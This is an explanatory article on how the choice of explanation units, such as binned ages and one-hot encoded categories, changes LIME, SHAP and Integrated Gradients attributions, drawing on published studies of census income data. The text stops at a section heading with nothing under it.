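# What counts as a feature when a model's prediction is explained: tables, time series, text and images

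## What an explanation scores when it scores features

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. It divides the input into parts and gives each part a number, positive if the part pushed the model's output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model predicting that a patient has flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor who sees the list can decide whether to believe the prediction. Developers use such lists to catch a model that has learned the wrong thing, such as one that diagnoses patients from their ID numbers. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they are produced after training and don't change the model.

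People in this field use the word "feature" for at least three things. Engineers building a model use it for a model input, which is one of the numbers the model receives, such as the brightness of a pixel or the code for a word. People reading an explanation use it for whatever got a score, which may be a whole sentence or a patch of several thousand pixels. "Explanation unit" is a clearer name for this second sense. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use it for directions in a network's internal activity, which is a separate subject.

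In a table with a few plain columns, the model inputs can also serve as the explanation units, so the distinction is easy to miss. With text and images, the two almost never match. A text classifier may work from embeddings, long lists of numbers that encode words, while its explanation lists the words themselves. An image classifier receives three colour values per pixel, while its explanation highlights regions. Ribeiro and colleagues separate the two because no reader can follow an explanation when thousands of inputs contribute to the prediction, even if every weight is shown. Someone therefore has to choose the units and their granularity (how coarse or fine they are) before any score is computed.

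### Coding presence and absence

Most attribution methods that work by altering the input divide it into $d$ units and describe each altered version with a vector of $d$ digits, with 1 for a unit that is present and 0 for a unit that is absent. If each word of the review "The film was not good" is a unit, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) stands for the full sentence and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) stands for "The film was good". A sentiment model cannot use these vectors directly, so the method needs a rule that turns each one back into an input the model accepts. It then runs the model on many altered inputs and calculates from the outputs how much each unit matters. The resulting score for one unit and one prediction is called an attribution.

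Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the rule as $h_x$, with a subscript because the rule belongs to one input $x$. The fourth digit, for example, means "not" only in this review. The rule also needs a way to represent absence, called removal, such as deleting a word, painting over part of a photograph, or replacing the value in a column. If the replacement values come from one or more reference inputs, those inputs are called the baseline.

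Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all express their result in the same form:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z$ is the vector of zeros and ones, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of unit $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the starting value when every unit is absent. The formula only adds these values, so when two units interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, a method has to divide the joint effect between them. Methods differ largely in how they do this.

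*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) splits LIME-type explainers into three modules that a user can swap independently. One converts the input into units and back, one generates the altered inputs, and one fits a simple model to the results. Replacing any of these modules can change a score even if the explained model stays the same.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method uses only the model's outputs and needs no access to its internals.

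1. Divide the input into units, for example the words of a text or the superpixels of an image. A superpixel is a connected group of similar pixels.
2. Draw random vectors $z'$ that keep some units and drop the rest. LIME also draws the number of units to keep at random.
3. Turn each vector into an actual input $z$ and record the model's output $f(z)$, usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
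5. Fit a linear model $g$ that makes the weighted squared error as small as possible, and allow at most $K$ units to have a non-zero coefficient:

$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The linear model $g$ is a surrogate, a simple model that only has to approximate the real one near one input. Its coefficients are the attributions, and the limit $K$ keeps the list of them short enough to read.

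Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME's explanation of one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. The explanation could expose the classifier's reliance on these words because each word was a unit with its own score.

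A fault that does not correspond to any unit is much harder to see. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of present and absent superpixels can express it, however many altered images the method tries. They also note that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no short linear formula will approximate it faithfully.

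### Shapley values and the rule that they sum

LIME's weights come from a reasonable guess about what "near" should mean, whereas Shapley values start from a list of requirements. Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. In an explanation, the units take the place of the participants.

Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ units and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the units in $S$ are present. Now add the units one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes as each arrives. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is the average of its changes over all possible orders:

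$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change that $i$ makes when it joins the units in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

The sum rule follows directly. In any single order the output starts at $v(\varnothing)$, with nothing present, and ends at $v(N)$, with everything present, so the changes along the way must add up to the difference. That holds for every order and therefore for the average:

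$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(\text{baseline})$$

With a set of baseline inputs, the last term is the model's average output over the set. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total obeys this rule and three others: interchangeable units get equal scores, a unit that never changes the output gets zero, and when two games are combined linearly, their scores combine in the same way. Lundberg and Lee applied the result to explanations under the name SHAP, which now covers a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values. Computing them exactly requires the output for all $2^d$ sets of units, which is rarely possible with more than about 20 units.

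Their model-agnostic version, KernelSHAP, looks like LIME with different weights. It fits the same kind of linear model to the same kind of zero-one vectors, but the weight of a vector with $|z|$ units present is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

With ten units, KernelSHAP gives a vector that keeps or drops a single unit 70 times the weight of one that keeps five, whereas LIME's weights only fall as more of the input is removed. KernelSHAP also gives the empty and full vectors infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on both and so enforces the sum rule. LIME's default weights do not produce Shapley values, and its scores need not add up to any particular total.

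Shapley's theorem takes $v$ as given, and much of the disagreement is over how to define it. One option, the baseline version, fills the absent units with baseline values, whatever the present values are. Another, the conditional version, averages the model's output over inputs that match the present units, $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The two agree when the units are statistically independent, which they seldom are in real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes researchers on both sides. Critics of the conditional version object that it credits a unit for its correlation with other units. Critics of the baseline version reply that it tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. For instance, if two columns always hold the same value, there is no reason to expect sensible output from the model on an input where they differ.

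The choice of baseline also affects the scores, even in tiny models. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), both Shapley values are 1/2. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first unit gets 0 because it is already at its final value, and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct, but they compare the prediction with different baselines.

### Integrated Gradients

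A third approach, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), starts from the gradient instead of switching units on and off. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly, but the gradient at the input itself can mislead. The paper gives the example of a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For an input on the flat stretch, the gradient is zero, so a score based on it would be zero too, even though that variable accounts for the entire output.

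Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives the baseline, often a black image or, for text, an embedding made of zeros. At $\alpha = 1$ it receives the real input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The scores again add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, here by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method needs a model with gradients, so it works on neural networks but not on decision trees.

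Integrated Gradients can also disagree with Shapley values on the same baseline. Let the output be the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the full score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Shapley values give each number 1/2, because changing either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

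Integrated Gradients was originally argued to be the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four other sets of conditions, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods. None of these theorems addresses the choice of units to score. Integrated Gradients produces one score per model input, and anyone who wants a score for a word or a region has to combine those scores afterwards, usually by adding them.

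### What merging two units does to a third

Adding scores can be a problem even when they are all in the same unit, as a model with three parts shows. Suppose the output is 1 if $c$ is present together with $a$ or $b$ (or both), and 0 otherwise. For example, a filter might flag a letter as an invoice if it contains a total ($c$) and either the word "invoice" ($a$) or a payment deadline ($b$). The letter contains all three parts and the baseline is an empty page, so the scores must sum to 1.

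Three units can arrive in six orders, and in each order exactly one arrival switches the output from 0 to 1.

| Order of arrival | Unit that switches the output |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | c |
| b, a, c | c |
| a, c, b | c |
| b, c, a | c |
| c, a, b | a |
| c, b, a | b |

The Shapley value of $c$ is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and $a$ and $b$ get 1/6 each. If $a$ and $b$ are instead treated as a single unit that is present or absent as a whole, only two orders remain. Each unit makes the difference in one of them, so $c$ and the combined unit get 1/2 each.

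The merged unit scores 1/2, more than the 1/3 that its members scored in total. The score of $c$ has dropped from 2/3 to 1/2, although $c$, the model, the input and the baseline are unchanged. It dropped because $c$ gets credit whenever at least one of its partners comes before it in the order. That happens in two thirds of the orders when there are two separate partners, and in half of them when there is one merged partner.

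The effect grows with finer division. If someone splits the merged unit into $n$ pieces, any one of which is enough alongside $c$, then $c$ gets $n/(n+1)$. With nine pieces, $c$ gets 0.9 and each piece gets about 0.01, so a reader of the chart would dismiss all nine. If the model requires all nine pieces, each of the ten units gets 0.1 and $c$ looks minor. Finer units can therefore raise or lower a neighbour's score, depending on whether the pieces can replace one another or are all required.

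Merging features is safe when the group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) show in *groupShapley* that this holds if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. The three-part model fails the first condition because $c$ has no effect without the others. When the two values differ, Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, since it is not in general a Shapley value. They say there is no gold standard for forming groups, but suggest grouping columns by meaning (such as everything about a house's location) or by how strongly they depend on each other. They also think it can help to explain the same prediction under several groupings.

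Integrated Gradients has the same problem. A smooth version of the rule is $c(a + b - ab)$, which gives the same outputs whenever each part is 0 or 1. Along the straight line from all zeros to all ones, the method gives $c$ a score of 2/3 and $a$ and $b$ 1/6 each, the same as before. The scores of $a$ and $b$ add up to 1/3, but a Shapley calculation that treats the pair as one feature gives it 1/2. Two analysts could therefore report different scores for the same region of the same input without either making an arithmetic mistake.

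*Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes grouping variables that interact in the model and giving each group one score as a "super-feature", so that the method never has to divide a joint effect. This removes the arbitrary split but loses detail. In the three-part model, all the parts interact, so the whole letter would get a single score of 1 and the reader would learn nothing about $c$.

### Deleting, painting over and redrawing

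The example changes the units but keeps the meaning of absence fixed. In practice, both change together. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, argue that the choice of units and of how to remove them defines the question an explanation answers. A score measures the effect of changing a 1 to a 0, and what that change means depends on the coding. Two explanations that code the input differently therefore answer different questions, even if the same software produced both. Sokol and Flach complain that most users never make this choice and accept the coding that came with the first popular tools.

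Sokol and Flach find that the coding works best for text. Deleting a word from a sentence leaves a shorter sentence, and text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so it is easy to ask whether the output would change if the word were not there. They note that this advantage comes more from the classifiers than from the coding. They may still slightly overstate how well the coding suits text. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an acceptable input with the opposite meaning, and other deletions leave strings that nobody would write.

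An image classifier expects a value for every pixel, so a method can't delete part of an image the way it can delete words from a sentence. It can only replace a region, typically with a flat colour, and has to assume that the colour itself doesn't affect the prediction. The method therefore tests whether the output would change if a patch of that colour replaced the region. Still, once someone has chosen the regions and the colour, each vector of zeros and ones corresponds to exactly one altered image.

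Most models require a value in every column of a table, so "present" has to mean "has the same value as the row being explained" and "absent" has to mean "has some other value". Sokol and Flach give the example of a food product with 70 g of sugar per 100 g, where a product with no sugar and a product of pure sugar both count as lacking the property. The usual remedy is to divide the numbers into ranges, or bins, and check whether a value falls in the same range. But to run the model, the method must turn a range such as "between 40 and 80" back into a specific value, which it does by drawing one at random.

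Sokol and colleagues had already found that this step makes LIME's explanations of tabular data vary from run to run, a defect other researchers had noticed but not explained. Each time LIME has to rebuild a row, it draws values at random from a bell curve fitted to the values in each bin and cut off at the bin's edges. The suggested repair is to generate complete rows first, then convert them to bins and keep both versions, so that nothing needs rebuilding. This is possible only for tables, since random grids of pixels or strings of letters would be meaningless. It also requires more care in generating rows close to the original, because the bins no longer ensure this. Some randomness remains, since the rows are still a random sample.

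### Tests of faithfulness and stability

If different units lead to different scores, we need a way to tell which scores to trust. Nobody has the true attributions to compare them with, so researchers test other properties. Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model does when units are removed or restored. Stability is how little the scores change when the same explanation is computed again.

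The most common tests of faithfulness for images are the deletion and insertion curves from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Deletion removes the units one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a baseline image and adds the units in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise early and the area is large. In the three-part model, deletion in the order $c$, $a$, $b$ gives outputs of 1, 0, 0, 0 and an area of 1/6. The poor order $a$, $b$, $c$ gives 1, 1, 0, 0 and an area of 1/2.

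These areas depend on several choices besides the ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a shape on a blank background can itself create evidence (an oval region may look like a "balloon"), so they start insertion from a blurred image, while for deletion they cover pixels with a constant value. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion, on the grounds that its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from a realistic one. It also reports that sharp importance maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, so granularity can affect the result. The area also depends on what the horizontal axis counts. Merging $a$ and $b$ in the three-part model raises the best deletion area from 1/6 to 1/4 if the axis counts units, but leaves it at 1/6 if the axis counts the share of the input removed and each part makes up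 a third of it.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a deeper objection before these curves existed. When the output drops after a removal, the unit may have been important, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. They found no empirical test that could distinguish between a badly behaved model, a bad attribution method and damage done by the alterations, so they turned to axioms.

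Local R-squared applies to methods like LIME that fit a surrogate. It compares the surrogate's errors on the altered inputs with the overall spread of the model's outputs $p$ around their mean $\bar p$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (p - g(z))^2}{\sum (p - \bar p)^2}$$

An R-squared of 1 means that the linear formula reproduces the model on those inputs, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average. For the three-part model, fitting a linear formula with a constant term to all eight vectors, equally weighted, gives coefficients of 3/4 for $c$ and 1/4 each for $a$ and $b$, with an R-squared of about 0.73. The coefficients add up to 5/4 although the output only rose by 1, so a surrogate can fit fairly well and still break the sum rule. With $a$ and $b$ merged, R-squared falls to 0.67. A high R-squared shows only that the formula fits the altered inputs the method tried, with whatever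 removal it used.

For stability, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, repeat an explanation $R$ times with the same model, input and units, and with fresh random vectors each time. They then compute Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their size, for every pair of runs, and take the average:

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\big(\phi^{(a)}, \phi^{(b)}\big)$$

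A result of 1 means every run ranked the units identically, and a result near 0 means the ranking was mostly chance. A method that returns the same wrong order every time also gets 1, so faithfulness needs a separate test. The result also cannot be used to compare word-level and sentence-level explanations directly, because their lists of scores have different entries.

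## Census records with age as a number or as an age band

Someone chose how to record each column in a table, even though columns with headings people understand, such as age, education or hours worked, can seem like ready-made units for an explanation. An age of 30 can go into a calculation as the number 30, as "25 to 34" or as "under 50", and all three will appear as "age" in the chart of scores.

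Analysts bin ages partly because people think in groups such as "middle-aged" more easily than in single years. Equal-width bands each cover the same number of years, while quantile bands each hold about the same number of people. A model trained on exact ages still takes a number as input, so a single value, such as the band's midpoint or the median age of the people in it, has to represent everyone in the band.

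In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender whose model wrongly turns down Ann, who is 30. The other applicants are 40, 40 and 50. With exact ages, SHAP gives age a high score. Worried about a lawsuit, the lender keeps the model but replaces exact ages with two bands, "under 50" and "50 and over", and the score for age shrinks.

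Suppose a model's output rises by one point per year of age, and the four applicants serve as the baseline. Their average age is 40, so Ann's age has a Shapley value of 30 − 40 = −10. If we replace each age with the median of its band, the three applicants under 50 all become 40, the fourth stays at 50, and the average rises to 42.5. Ann's age then scores 40 − 42.5 = −2.5. Her score shrinks by three quarters because being under 50 is more common among these applicants than being 30.

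### LIME's quartiles

According to LIME's documentation, the software by default divides every numeric column into quartiles, four bands with a quarter of the people in each. Users can choose ten bands instead or switch the binning off. The model still receives ordinary numbers. LIME uses the bands only in the explanation, where "age" counts as present if the age in an altered row falls in the same quartile as the person's age.

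The other three quartiles count as absent, whether the people in them are younger or older. Sokol and Flach object to using the same boundaries for every person. They compare it to cutting one photograph into superpixels and using the same outlines on an unrelated photograph.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically what the default settings produce. With enough random samples, LIME's scores settle near fixed values, and these depend on the person only through the bands. Two people who share a band in every column therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different predictions. For a linear model, the score of column $j$ is

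$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\left(\mu_{\text{own}} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b \neq \text{own}} \mu_b\right)$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the model's slope for that column, $p$ is the number of bands, and $\mu_b$ is the average value LIME draws in band $b$. In words, the score is the slope times the gap between the person's band and the average of the other bands.

For example, suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and the prediction rises by one point per year. The quartile bands meet at 35, 50 and 65, and their average ages are 27.5, 42.5, 57.5 and 72.5. LIME subtracts the average of the other three bands from the average of the person's own band, so someone aged 51 gets 57.5 − 47.5 = +10 and someone aged 49 gets 42.5 − 52.5 = −10. KernelSHAP, which compares the exact age with the average age of 50, would give them +1 and −1. With five bands, both people fall in the middle band, 44 to 56. LIME then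 gives both of them 0, because the average age is 50 both in that band and across the other four.

Garreau and von Luxburg also found that going from four bands to five pushed every score for a linear model close to zero, in an experiment with ten columns. They don't consider this a good property, since the model was using all ten. Thinner bands do bring the explanation closer to the person's actual values, and Garreau and von Luxburg suggest thinner bands or no binning for anyone who thinks the exact value matters.

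### Retraining on bands and leaving the model alone

Hwang and colleagues tested SHAP on ACS Income, a dataset drawn from the American Community Survey. Their version covers 46,144 people in Virginia in 2018, with eight features each. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

They ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they grouped age into bands in the training data and trained a new model for each set of bands. In the other, they trained a single model on exact ages and changed only the ages that went into the explanation.

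Hwang and colleagues' most striking example uses a fixed model. For one person, age had a score of 0.99 and ranked first. When they cut age into 12 equal-width bands and represented each band by its median age, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth, although both explanations still pointed to the same prediction. One passage in their paper gives the original score as −0.59, so the fall in rank is more reliable than the fall in score. In a second dataset, about public health insurance, a 22-year-old's age stood out as low until it was put in a band, when its score became negligible.

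The results for the whole dataset come from the retrained models. With five or ten bands, the rank of age changed by as much as 20 places for some people. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The changes varied across age groups, and the third band was the most volatile. The average importance of age increased with the number of bands.

These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than the single example is. A model given only one of five age bands for each person has less information about age than one given age in years, so it may really rely on age less. If so, a lower score is correct for the new model. The shift of 20 places is the largest, not a typical one. Eight features can't produce a shift that large, so the ranking must have counted the separate columns into which the categories had been split.

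Hwang and colleagues also show that someone can choose bands that make a protected attribute such as age look unimportant while the model still uses it.

### Measuring the noise first

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, first measured how much SHAP and LIME scores vary between runs, then examined what binning adds to that variation.

Patel used Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census with a similar task, and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 200. Patel then froze the forest and checked afterwards that no tree had changed. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people with exact ages and with six kinds of age bands: three, five or ten bands, of either equal width or equal numbers of people. For the banded versions, Patel replaced each person's age with the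 midpoint of their band. With three bands of equal numbers of people, the oldest band runs from 44 to 90, so the forest receives a 45-year-old as a 67-year-old.

This test required turning off LIME's own quartile binning, which would otherwise have put age into bands in every condition, including the one with exact ages.

Patel measured the noise floor by explaining the prediction for each person several times, with exact ages and different random seeds, and recording how much the age score changed. The typical change was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The table gives the median change due to binning and its ratio to that floor. The ratios are easier to compare than the raw changes because KernelSHAP's scores are in units of probability and LIME's are slopes.

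| Bands for age | KernelSHAP: change in age score | Ratio to its noise | LIME: change in age score | Ratio to its noise | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, quantile | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
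| 5, quantile | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, quantile | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's scores changed by more than their noise in all six cases, with changes 2.4 to 59 times the noise. LIME's scores did so in two cases, both with only three age bands, and one of those changes no longer exceeds the noise if the scores are expressed as shares of the total. Without the noise floor for comparison, all six LIME results would have looked like effects of binning.

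When the ratio is below 1, a user who ran LIME once on each version couldn't tell the effect of the bands from ordinary variation. Binning may still have had an effect. Patel compared the exact and banded versions using the same random draws, which cancels much of the noise, but measured the floor across different draws.

KernelSHAP's ratios also depend on what the floor includes. Patel describes one baseline of 40 people, and the repeats seem to have varied only the sets of columns that KernelSHAP sampled. Drawing a new baseline for each repeat would probably have raised the floor and lowered the factor of 59.

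The usual checks on a model would not have revealed these changes. The forest's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, was 0.914 with exact ages and never fell below 0.909 with bands. Yet between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, had a large change in their KernelSHAP age score and no change in predicted class. Patel counted a change as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes caused by noise. LIME's local R-squared did not reveal the changes either. Its median stayed at about 0.54 throughout, even with the three equal-width bands that clearly changed LIME's scores.

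But the rankings barely changed. The median Spearman correlation between the original and new orders of the 12 columns was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the two top-three lists shared a median of three columns in every case. For LIME, rerunning it with exact ages changed the order more than binning did, though the difference in random draws also affects this comparison.

### A changed person against a changed baseline

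Freezing the model seems to isolate the explanation, since nothing about the model can change. Patel shows that under KernelSHAP it does something else.

Let $q$ be the binning step, which replaces a person's age with the midpoint of its band and leaves the other columns alone. KernelSHAP builds its altered rows by mixing the person $x$ with a row $b$ from the baseline. Columns in the set $S$ come from the person and the rest come from the baseline row. Since $q$ changes only one column, it makes no difference whether the binning comes before or after the mixing:

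$$q(\text{mix}(x, b, S)) = \text{mix}(q(x), q(b), S)$$

Take a person aged 30, a baseline row aged 45, and three equal-width bands from 17 to 90. The age in the mixed row is 30 if age is present and 45 if it is absent, and binning turns these into 29.2 and 53.5. If the binning comes first, the person is 29.2 and the baseline row is 53.5, and mixing them gives the same two possibilities. The frozen model $f$ therefore receives identical rows either way and returns identical outputs. With $B$ for the whole baseline,

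$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

The left side gives the scores for the original person when the model has a binning step in front. The right side gives the scores for a person of a different age, using the original model without that step and a baseline of different ages. Patel ran both versions for 12 people with two kinds of bands, and the scores matched exactly.

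In the example with Ann, SHAP's −2.5 is thus the correct Shapley value for a 40-year-old compared with applicants who average 42.5, but it would be wrong to read it as the effect of being 30.

With its quartiles off, LIME doesn't only mix existing values but also draws new ages from a bell curve, and it might draw 38. If the model has a binning step in front of it, that step changes 38 to 29.2 before the model receives it, but LIME still fits its straight line using 38. If the person and the training data are put into bands first and the model has no binning step, the model receives 38. Because the model's inputs differ, the two procedures can produce different scores. Patel found coefficients up to 0.016 apart, more than twice the median change that the coarsest bands caused in LIME's age score.

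This may partly explain why LIME's scores changed less, since a straight line fitted across several bands tends to smooth out the steps between them. Another possible reason is the sum rule. When binning changes the model's output, the columns' Shapley values have to change to match, whereas LIME can absorb the change in the constant term of its formula. Across people, the change in KernelSHAP's age score correlated with the change in predicted probability at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.1 for LIME. LIME's noise may also hide an effect of similar size. Patel's experiment can't separate these explanations, so LIME's smaller response is weak evidence that it is the more robust method.

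### Whether the two studies conflict

Hwang and colleagues report that rankings shift by up to 20 places, while Patel reports that they hardly move. Part of the gap comes from retraining. The 20-place shifts involve a new model trained for each set of bands, while Patel's main results all come from one frozen forest. Patel also trained a second forest on banded ages and explained its predictions for 60 people. The typical change in KernelSHAP's age score, as a share of the total, was about twice as large as with the frozen forest and five bands.

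The measures also differ, because Hwang and colleagues followed only the rank of age, while a Spearman correlation covers the whole list. With 12 columns, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.993, and moving one column by two places gives 0.979, which is Patel's lowest median. Even a fall from first to fifth, as in Hwang and colleagues' example, would leave the correlation at 0.93, which most readers would take as a sign of stability. In Patel's results, the rank of age alone moved by at least one place for 80% of people under KernelSHAP with three equal-width bands, and for 62% under LIME.

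This doesn't explain everything, because a fall from first to fifth would also take age out of the top three, which Patel's overlap measure would detect. The top three stayed the same in at least half of Patel's comparisons, but the median doesn't describe the other half. Patel's claim that the top of the ranking never moves is true of the typical person but may not be true of everyone. Hwang and colleagues found drops of three to five places among people for whom age had ranked first, and Patel gives no separate results for that group.

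The data, models and units also differ. Patel's scores are probabilities. Hwang and colleagues read the predicted class from the sign of the scores' sum, which suggests log-odds, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.37 can't be compared with Patel's 0.0215. Their choice of the median instead of the midpoint matters a little. When Patel used the median with five equal-width bands, KernelSHAP's change rose by about a third.

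I see no contradiction between the two sets of results, but neither study shows how often a fixed model produces a fall as steep as the one in Hwang and colleagues' example. Patel also points out that they did not compare their changes with SHAP's own noise.

A later paper, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), supplies some of the missing noise measurements. It reran SHAP on ACS Income and three other datasets, keeping the model and the person fixed but using a fresh baseline of 100 people each time. For pairs of runs, it compared the disagreement between the top-three lists with the disagreement between randomly shuffled rankings. Up to 24% of pairs on ACS Income, and up to 49% on a credit dataset, disagreed more than the shuffled rankings did. The highest figures came from a neural network, so they don't carry over directly to XGBoost. Still, when someone's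 top three changes after binning, a second run without binning could in some cases have produced the same change.

In that study the rankings changed while the sizes of the scores looked stable, the reverse of Patel's finding. Much of the difference comes from the standards used to judge changes in size. Hwang, Lee and colleagues used the distance between randomly generated sets of scores, which is a loose standard, while Patel used the much smaller differences between reruns. Hwang, Lee and colleagues also drew new baselines, which can easily reorder features whose scores are close together.

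### Reading the top three or reading the sizes

In Patel's experiment, the three most important features were usually the same whichever age bands were used. The list is less dependable when the third and fourth scores are close, or when age ranks first and the bands are coarse. A few reruns with new baselines will show whether the list is stable. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that on the credit dataset even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs, so a single run is a poor basis for telling an applicant what to change.

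Readers who use the sizes of the scores, whether to compare age with occupation or to tell an applicant that age counted "a little", need to be more careful. With three equal-width bands, the share of the total score that KernelSHAP gave to age typically changed by about five percentage points, with the same forest and almost the same accuracy. These readers need to know the bands, the value that represented each band and the baseline, because a score for "age" may describe someone several years older or younger than the person in the record. With LIME, they also need to know whether quartile binning was on, and they need several runs before treating a small difference between two scores as real.

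## Categories such as race and occupation, as one column or many

Engineers have to turn a category such as occupation into numbers before most models can use it. The usual way is one-hot encoding, which replaces the column with one column for each possible value and puts a 1 in the column that applies.

| Occupation | nurse | driver | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver | 0 | 1 | 0 |
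| Teacher | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Patel's version of the Adult census data, eight of the 12 columns hold categories, and encoding them with one column per category gives the model 106 columns. Occupation alone accounts for 15. If each encoded column gets its own score, a person with one job gets 15 occupation scores, most of them for jobs the person doesn't have.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the problem using a medical model that receives "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no" as two columns. For a non-smoker, an explanation might give both columns a high score, which repeats the same fact. Or it might give a high score to "smoker = yes" being 0 and a low score to "smoker = no" being 1, which makes little sense to a reader because both mean that the person doesn't smoke.

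### People with two jobs or none

Treating encoded columns as separate units also changes which rows the method tests the model on. Suppose KernelSHAP explains a prediction about a nurse, using a driver as the baseline. If it takes the "nurse" column from the nurse and the "driver" column from the driver, the mixed row has a 1 in both. If it takes them the other way round, the row has a 0 in both and so has no occupation.

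LIME has the same problem, because it alters each encoded column independently. If three occupations are equally common and each column is drawn according to how often it contains a 1, only 4/9 of the rows have exactly one occupation. With 15 equally common occupations, the share falls to about 38%. The other rows have no occupation or more than one. The training data contained no such rows, so the model's predictions for them have little to do with its predictions for real people.

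Patel avoided this by applying both methods to the 12 original columns and encoding the data just before it reached the model. LIME also needs a list of the columns that hold categories, so that it replaces one occupation with another. Even then, it draws a value for each column independently. Adult has separate columns for sex and relationship, so LIME can still produce a woman recorded as a husband.

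The baseline can also bring the problem back. KernelSHAP users often summarize a large baseline as a few average rows, but the average of two occupation codes may be a fraction, which the encoding step turns into a row of zeros. Patel therefore used 40 real people as the baseline.

### Adding the scores up or scoring the column once

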